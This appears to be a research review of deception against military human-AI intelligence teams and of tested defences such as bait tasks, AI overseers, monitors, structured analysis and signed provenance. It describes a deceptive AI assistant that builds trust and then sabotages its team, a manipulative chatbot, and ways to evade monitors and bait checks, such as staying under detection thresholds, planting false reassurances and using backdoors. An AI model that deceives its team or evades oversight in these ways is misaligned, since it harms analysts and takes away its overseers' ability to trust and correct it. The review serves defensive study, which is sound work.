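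With more sensors, a deceiver also has to keep more evidence consistent. An inflatable tank might fool a camera, but radar could detect that it contains little metal, and later images might show that it never leaves tracks. Ryan and Singer argue that cheap precision weapons, guided by military and commercial sensors, have made deception harder.

Others argue that the same technology creates new opportunities for deception. War on the Rocks argues that armies can no longer hide their movements, so they have to give the enemy false explanations for them. Homeland Security News Wire argues that a military AI system becomes more useful but also more exposed as it holds more data, and that AI also helps adversaries forge images and documents. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes fakes from the Iran war, including AI-altered satellite images of US installations and pictures of damage to the aircraft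 carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Their circulation does not prove that any intelligence service believed them.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a decoy has a 50% chance of fooling each of three independent sensors. It then has a 12.5% chance of fooling all three and an 87.5% chance of fooling at least one. A commander who waits for all three to agree is fairly safe, but if any single detection triggers a response, adding sensors makes it easier for the deceiver to provoke one.

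A column of tanks stays hidden only if every sensor misses it, so adding sensors makes a force harder to hide. More sensors also make a detailed false story harder to support, but they can make it easier to cause false alarms and exhaust the people who investigate them.

Real sensors are often not independent. Cloud can block several cameras at once, and one piece of software may classify all their images. Commanders may also lack time to use another sensor. With a day to decide, they can wait for another satellite pass, but with two minutes they may have to act on the first detection. The Atlantic Council analysis warns that AI shortens decision times, and that large amounts of noisy data can leave commanders with a less clear picture than before. An army that uses AI mainly to act faster could therefore lose much of the protection its extra sensors provide.

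### Secrecy and selection

There seems to be no confirmed public case in which an adversary deceived both a military AI system and the analyst using it. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because several things would keep them out of the public record.

US doctrine limits knowledge of a deception plan to the people who need it. An army that has found a signature the enemy's classifier accepts will want to use it again, so it has good reason to stay silent. The victims may not know they were deceived, and if they find out, they may keep it secret to avoid embarrassment or to hide how they found out.

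Failed attempts are just as hard to count. An analyst may never see a decoy that a classifier rejects, and if an analyst dismisses a forged document as unreliable, perhaps nobody will ask who forged it. A service that recognises a deception may also pretend to believe it in order to learn what the enemy wants it to do.

The known cases became public for particular reasons. Reality Defender had a product to sell, CNN's sources talked about an error that officials had caught, and the Pokrovsk writer revealed a trick that anyone with a radio could copy. An uncaught AI error that led to a boarding might have reached the press as an ordinary intelligence failure, with no mention of a chatbot.

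Because only some cases become public, deception can look more or less effective than it is. Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions and 30 succeed. If the public learns of six successes and two failures, the apparent success rate is 75%. If the deceivers keep all but one of their successes secret and the targets expose nine failures, the apparent rate is 10%. Researchers who see only the public cases cannot recover the true rate of 30%.

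People also credit deception with effects that may have had other causes. An article from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes how Russia muddied intelligence and spread doubt among Western allies after the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta, in Syria. Washington then backed away from air strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. This sequence is consistent with successful deception, but it doesn't show that Washington would have ordered the strikes without the deception.

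Research does little to fill the gap. Ryan and Singer found that only a handful of the tens of thousands of public reports on lessons from Ukraine explored deception. They also quote a 2003 report for RAND, a US research institute, in which Gerwehr and Glenn judged the scientific literature on animal deception richer and more rigorous than that on military deception.

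## Tests of defences

Defences for human-machine teams protect the AI, the analyst, or the information both use. Most tests cover only one of these layers, and very few include an adversary who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Defences are also difficult to test on working analysts. Dstl points out that analysts rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently, and that the military has few people to spare for controlled tests. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, students and doctors.

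### DASH and bait tasks

A bait task has a known answer and is slipped into normal work to reveal a compromised team member. The "golden questions" that Tag and colleagues suggested work the same way. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues simulated a surveillance team that uses bait tasks. The team has several ground robots with cameras, an AI agent that classifies their pictures, a human analyst, and a command centre that assigns the work.

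The members coordinate through a shared mental model, a common record of the mission and the team. Each member has a partial record of the targets, the area, and what the others are doing, and the command centre regularly merges these records.

In a mission, the command centre sends the robots to look for a certain kind of object, such as suspicious vehicles. When one robot finds a likely target, nearby robots photograph it from other angles. The AI agent classifies the pictures and calculates its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty is above 0.25, the agent asks the analyst.

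The command centre gives every member a trust score:

T = (matches + 10) / (tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

Here "tasks" is the number of tasks the member has completed, "matches" is the number in which the member's result agreed with the consensus, and t is time. Trust in everyone who handled a picture, including the robot, rises when the AI and the analyst agree about it and falls when they disagree. Members with low scores also receive less information from their teammates.

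If a member's trust score drops below 0.3, the command centre sets a bait task. A robot has to photograph a planted object, the AI agent receives a simulated false detection, and the analyst receives an image whose content is already known. Passing restores full trust. If a member fails, the command centre reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI on verified data, or replaces the analyst, while spare members take over the work.

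Wan and colleagues compared four versions of the team, running 100 simulations of each. They normally assumed that an attack succeeds 30% of the time against a robot, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. The table shows approximate results from a harder test, in which they raised these rates to 60%, 40% and 20%.

| Version of the team | Missions that succeeded | AI compromised | Analyst compromised |
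|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Over 80% | 10% | Under 2% |
| Shared mental model and recovery, no bait | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| Recovery only | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| No shared model, bait or recovery | 10% | 95% | 90% |

The first two rows give the best estimate of what bait adds, because the other two versions also lack a shared mental model. But it is unclear how bait produced the gain. In the version without bait, low trust leads straight to recovery. If bait is used only when trust is already low, it can spare a healthy member needless recovery, but it cannot expose a compromised one sooner. Wan and colleagues also write that the command centre tests analysts periodically, which might explain part of the gain.

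The published success rates for DASH under the heaviest attacks are also inconsistent. The abstract gives about 80% for high attack rates, the results section gives 70% for the highest rate, and the conclusion gives 60%. All three are far above the undefended team's rate, which falls below 10%. DASH uses 20% to 30% more resources than the alternatives, or about 50% more in the hardest test.

### How an attacker could pass the bait

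The trust score measures agreement, so it is a poor guide when one attack deceives both the AI and the analyst. If both accept the same forgery, the command centre records a match. Under the published formula, a member who never matches the consensus falls below 0.3 after 23 tasks, and one who matches half the time does so after about 530. Even a member who always matches falls below 0.3 after about 1,200 tasks, because the score decays slowly with time. An AI and an analyst who make the same mistakes could therefore go untested for a long time unless the command centre also sends bait to trusted members.

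The analyst may never see a confident error by the AI, because the AI asks for help only when it is uncertain. Even then, the analyst has limited influence. The team calculates the probability of each type of object by multiplying the analyst's estimate by the AI's uncertainty and adding the AI's belief. Suppose the AI assigns 0.6 to "truck", 0.1 to "car" and 0.3 to uncertainty. An analyst who is certain that the object is a car raises its probability only to 0.4, so the team still reports a truck.

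Bait can also fail because the target recognises it. An analyst might remember an image that colleagues have already verified, and a planted object might look out of place. A disloyal analyst who recognises the bait only has to answer it honestly to regain full trust. A model with a backdoor can pass without recognising the bait, because ordinary bait would not contain its trigger. An honest analyst whom an adversary has deceived may also pass, because someone who can identify a real truck can still be fooled by a well-made forgery of one.

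Defenders could make bait harder to recognise by sending it at random times and basing it on deceptions the adversary has used. They would also need to tolerate honest mistakes. DASH replaces an analyst after one wrong answer, but even an analyst who gets 95% of bait images right has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 wrong.

The simulation does not include an adversary who learns to recognise bait, and nobody has tested DASH with real analysts. Wan and colleagues plan to do both. Their simulated attacks compromise the AI and the analyst separately, so the results don't show how well DASH would work against a single forgery that deceives both.

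### Language models as overseers

A second AI system can watch the team for signs of malicious behaviour. Musaffar and colleagues tested language models in this role on the 25 trivia games from *Learning to Lie*. The assistant in those games was honest for the first ten rounds, then attacked its team in 260 of the remaining 375 rounds (15 per game). The overseer saw the players' chat, everyone's answers and how the players divided their points, but not the trivia questions, and had to decide whether the assistant was malicious.

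With ten rounds to examine, OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time and GPT-4.1 81%, while GPT-4o did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The stronger models did almost as well with five rounds, but with only one, every standard model judged every assistant to be honest.

Musaffar and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1-mini on 50 labelled rounds. It caught every attack in the remaining games, but raised a false alarm in 17.8% of the rounds without an attack. To reduce the effect of false alarms, they accused the assistant only after three flagged rounds, which gave an accuracy of about 78%. A fixed limit of three would not work over many rounds, because at that rate an honest assistant would collect about 18 flags in 100 rounds.

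The overseer may also have had the correct answers, which a real one would lack. Musaffar and colleagues write that they withheld these answers, but their list of the data and their published instructions to the models both include them. An overseer with the answers can catch every lie by flagging every wrong answer. The honest assistant was wrong about a quarter of the time. If the assistant always answered correctly in the later rounds when it was not attacking, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 17% of the rounds without an attack, almost the same rate as the trained model's.

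If errors are independent, counting wrong answers over ten rounds would identify the malicious assistant about 93% of the time, which is more often than any of the language models did. Intelligence teams have no answer key, so an overseer would probably find the task much harder. The models in the test are also old by late-2026 standards, and the attacker did not know that an overseer was watching. An attacker that knew could lie rarely enough to stay below the detection threshold.

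### An overseer that reads false material

Musaffar and colleagues did not test an overseer that reads the same poisoned documents as the assistant. The closest evidence comes from software security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that supposedly came from an analysis program. Some notes contained a false assurance that the code had a necessary safety check, and others contained a false warning that a check was missing.

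In a study with 16,572 audits, Liu and Gao found that false assurances misled models from four companies more than false alarms did. The assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. An adversary who can write in the material an overseer reads would therefore do better to plant reassurance, such as a note that someone has already verified a document.

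Telling the models how to treat the notes did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they made a model check each claim against the code in a separate step, then showed it which claims were false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not significant. The method also requires a reliable source to check claims against. The models could read the code, but an overseer in an intelligence team may have only documents that the adversary has shaped.

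An overseer's warning also has to change what the person does. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. For example, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. For some participants, a separate AI system monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked when the system detected manipulation.

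Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the monitor and 53.7% when it gave a warning they could dismiss. Those who had to write a reply to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. A briefing beforehand did not significantly help. Most participants never reported any manipulation, so the warnings apparently changed their decisions without making them better at noticing it. The adversary's best response would be to avoid the behaviour the monitor is designed to detect. A monitor can detect flattery from the text alone, but to detect a false claim in neutral prose, it needs accurate information to check the claim against.

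### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Analysts who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that make people think about a problem before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such methods in an experiment with 199 people. The methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

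Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice seems to help most when the advice is wrong. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy a misleading one. Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than those who had no AI.

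With an AI that is usually right, the order may matter less. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders on 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, not a significant difference. But the clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient. The trial did not include any deliberately false advice, so it measures how giving their own diagnosis first affects clinicians' ordinary work more than how well it protects them from an attack.

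Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI was copying the clinicians. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. An analyst who has already fallen for a forgery could therefore receive false confirmation from the AI. Keeping the analyst's judgement out of the AI's input would avoid this.

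Other studies found no benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations among 373 participants predicting psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 Americans practised checking health claims in different ways, including with an assistant that showed either its answer or the evidence first. About a week later, people who saw the evidence first were no better at judging new claims without the AI. This result concerns learning and doesn't show whether the method helps people resist deception, because the assistant was always correct.

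Several of the attacks described earlier worked on people who had answered before they saw the AI's advice, including the trivia players in *Learning to Lie*, the participants in Lu and colleagues' bird experiment and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. An informed adversary would therefore choose cases in which the analyst's first judgement is likely to be weak. The adversary could also forge the original material, which would make the analyst's independent judgement wrong as well.

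The method also takes time. An analyst cannot judge thousands of images before the AI sorts them, so an agency would have to reserve the method for important cases and perhaps a random sample of the rest.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods meant to make analysts' reasoning more careful. Heuer developed one of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Analysts list the possible explanations and all the evidence, then mark in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it does not help them choose. The most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how much their conclusion depends on a few important pieces of evidence and list future events that would show it to be wrong.

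Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is relevant to deception because it includes asking whether someone planted the evidence, as *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) notes. But controlled tests of ACH have been disappointing.

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in different layouts. The ACH table did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that supports an explanation and neglect evidence against it, but swapping the table's rows and columns did. The ACH table also did not make people more sensitive to how credible each piece of evidence was, the result most relevant to planted evidence.

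Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in a second study showed no confirmation bias, so analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may address a problem that many professionals don't have. In an earlier trial that Dhami and colleagues describe, half of the 50 analysts received training in ACH. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. However, 80% of the untrained analysts arranged the evidence in a table similar to the one ACH uses, so the trial partly compared ACH with an informal version of the same method.

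In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students act as expert witnesses for the defence, the prosecution or the court. Witnesses for the defence gave more weight to evidence that favoured the defence than witnesses for the prosecution did. Using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly change this difference. The comparison group followed the standard German procedure, which also requires experts to consider other explanations, so a small benefit from ACH's stricter format could have gone undetected.

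Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 paper tested ACH against an adversary who knew analysts were using it. Suppose an army is preparing an invasion. Analysts have two pieces of evidence against "invasion" and four against "exercise", so ACH favours "invasion". The adversary then plants three reports that conflict with an invasion, such as messages about soldiers' leave. There are now five pieces of evidence against "invasion" and still four against "exercise", so ACH favours "exercise".

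Dhami and colleagues mention the criticism that ACH discourages analysts from considering how items of evidence depend on each other. Three planted reports from one source, or an AI's label and the doctored image behind it, can therefore count as separate evidence. Heuer's check for the items that most affect the conclusion could expose the problem. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) uses a worked example about a hijacked ship to show that removing a few observations can change an ACH result considerably. An analyst who finds such items can verify them first.

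*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cites an argument that intelligence agencies adopt techniques like these because they seem good, without testing them rigorously.

### Treating the AI as a source

Intelligence officers who recruit human informants keep records of how reliable each one has been. In an article for The Cipher Brief, three career intelligence officers propose doing the same for AI models. They recommend choosing a model for its record on the specific task and learning where it tends to make things up. Each time analysts use the model, they should save the question and answer, note which parts other sources support, record their own independent judgment, and later check whether the answer was right. If a model's reliability falls too far, the agency should stop using it.

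In the case of the Chinese ship, such a record would have shown commanders that a chatbot had assessed the cargo and whether anyone had confirmed its claim. The officers base the proposal on professional experience, though, and report no test of it. An informed adversary would let the model build up a good track record before corrupting it, as the attacker in *Learning to Lie* did. Checking old answers exposes this only if the correct answers eventually become known. A model can also be reliable on almost every topic except the one the adversary has poisoned, so a good overall track record would be weak evidence of its reliability on that topic.

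### Signed provenance records

Provenance is a verifiable record of where information came from and how it was changed. The main industry system for images, video and sound is C2PA, which companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft support. A camera or program attaches a record to the file with details such as the device, the time and any edits. It also calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret key. If someone changes a protected part of the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

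A valid signature from a trusted signer shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). Such signatures could stop an attack like the one on CT scans in *CT-GAN*. If the scanner signed every scan, the radiologist's software could detect a change made on the way to the hospital's archive, which would protect both the radiologist and the diagnostic AI.

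The signature does not show that the scene is real. An army could place an inflatable tank beside a bridge and photograph it with an untampered camera. The record would correctly give the camera, time and place, and confirm that nobody had edited the picture, even though the tank was fake. Someone could also photograph a high-quality print of a fake image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about written claims in the record, where a signature shows who signed a claim but not whether it is accurate.

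Image-signing software may be unable to verify that an image came from a camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that a signing program accepts whatever pixels it receives, so an attacker who feeds it a fake video gets a valid signature. The paper proposes moving the protection closer to the camera's sensor, but this would not help against a physical decoy such as an inflatable tank, because the camera would be signing a real image of the decoy.

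C2PA also has technical weaknesses. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, concluded that it does not yet meet its own security goals and is unsuitable for uses such as journalism or legal evidence. They showed several problems:

- **Cancelled certificates:** A photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool rejected it.
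- **False locations:** The researchers changed the location stored in a Google Pixel 10 Pro photograph without invalidating the signature, because the phone left that part of the file unprotected.
- **False times:** They replaced the timestamp that supposedly shows when a file was signed, and the checking tools did not notice.
- **Expired records:** A signed image from Arizona's state government passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

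A false location or time could be enough to deceive an intelligence analyst. For example, a genuine photograph of a tank column from last year's exercise becomes false evidence when someone gives it today's date. Golaszewski and colleagues recommended ways to fix these problems. Google and C2PA adopted some of their recommendations, but the April 2026 version of the standard did not address any of the researchers' concerns.

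A missing provenance record proves little, since taking a screenshot can remove it, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. An adversary who wants analysts to reject a genuine photograph could strip its record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* also warns that signing on personal devices could lead to genuine content being labelled as synthetic. In intelligence work, provenance is therefore most useful for an agency's own sensors and files, where the agency controls the keys. It is much less useful for photographs and documents that analysts collect from strangers.

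### Separate channels and ground truth

An agency can also compare information from channels that an adversary would have to deceive separately, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and human reports. This protects both the AI and the analyst as long as the channels are independent. DASH uses a simple version in which several robots photograph the same object and a robot that disagrees with the rest loses trust. In its hardest test, about 65% of the robots were compromised, and they could have outvoted the honest ones if they had coordinated their false reports. Honest robots could also all mistake an inflatable tank for a real one, since they all rely on photographs.

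An informed adversary would look for something the channels share, such as a language model that summarises all of them or a news report they all repeat. The agency can make this harder by keeping the original material from each channel and having different people or systems assess it before anyone combines the results.

In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) argues that armies should collect more information through people on the ground, because AI can fill the internet with convincing fakes. Soldiers and visiting academics would observe local conditions and write reports in a standard format for the military's AI systems. Analysts could then check the AI's output about a town against reports from people who have been there.

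Krohley offers no test of the proposal and runs an advisory company that specialises in this kind of analysis. It would help most with false claims that a visitor can easily check, such as whether Russian forces hold a village. It would not help much in places that observers cannot reach. Krohley calls human observation the only reliable way to establish the facts, but adversaries have long staged scenes for observers and recruited informants, as Britain did when it turned German agents in the Second World War. If an AI system treats observers' reports as verified truth, one false report could affect many of its answers.

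### How the defences compare

No single defence protects every layer, and the ones that are easiest to introduce have some of the weakest evidence.

| Defence | What it protects | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait tasks | Robots, AI and analyst | One simulation, in *DASH* | A backdoored model or deceived analyst can pass |
| AI overseer | The AI's advice | Replay of 25 trivia games | It can believe the same false material |
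| Warnings from a separate monitor | Analyst | Experiment with 150 people | It has to recognise the deception itself |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Analyst | Mixed, with most benefit when the AI is wrong | Forged originals mislead the first judgement too |
| ACH | Analyst | Mostly no benefit in controlled tests | Planted reports can count as separate evidence |
| Treating the AI as a source | Analyst | Professional experience only | An adversary can wait for a good record |
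| Signed provenance | Information | Technical analyses | A signed picture can show a staged scene |
| Separate channels | Information | Theory and one simulation | Channels may share a weak point |
| Human-collected ground truth | Information | Argument only | People can be deceived or recruited |

### The cost of suspicion

All of these defences can lead analysts to reject good information. In an invented example, 950 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are right, and a defence makes the analyst reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The analyst avoids 30 errors but discards 95 right outputs. The defence is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. During an attack that makes over 14% of the outputs wrong, the same defence would be worthwhile even if both mistakes were equally harmful.

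An agency rarely knows how many outputs are wrong, and because most information is genuine, permanent suspicion will often do more harm than good. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings about AI errors can make people less likely to adopt an AI's biases, but a permanent warning may also make them less likely to accept good advice.

An adversary can exploit this drawback by letting analysts discover a few crude forgeries before a genuine warning arrives. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) describe a related danger in public debate, where the people behind a disinformation campaign can benefit from a backlash against the government's countermeasures.

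Defences can also remove uncompromised members from the team. In DASH, an adversary who corrupts only the AI causes disagreements that lower the analyst's trust score as well as the AI's. The honest analyst then has to pass a bait task, and is replaced after one ordinary mistake. An attacker might achieve as much this way as by deceiving the analyst.

Having the AI withhold doubtful answers involves a similar trade-off. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld its inaccurate predictions and told clinicians that it deferred to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions. An adversary who can make the AI uncertain could cause such misses on purpose, as in denial of decision.

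A test of any defence should measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does. Bait tasks could measure both in an agency's daily work if they included genuine reports that look suspicious as well as convincing forgeries. If they included only forgeries, an analyst who rejects all of them but also rejects most suspicious-looking genuine reports would appear to be doing well.
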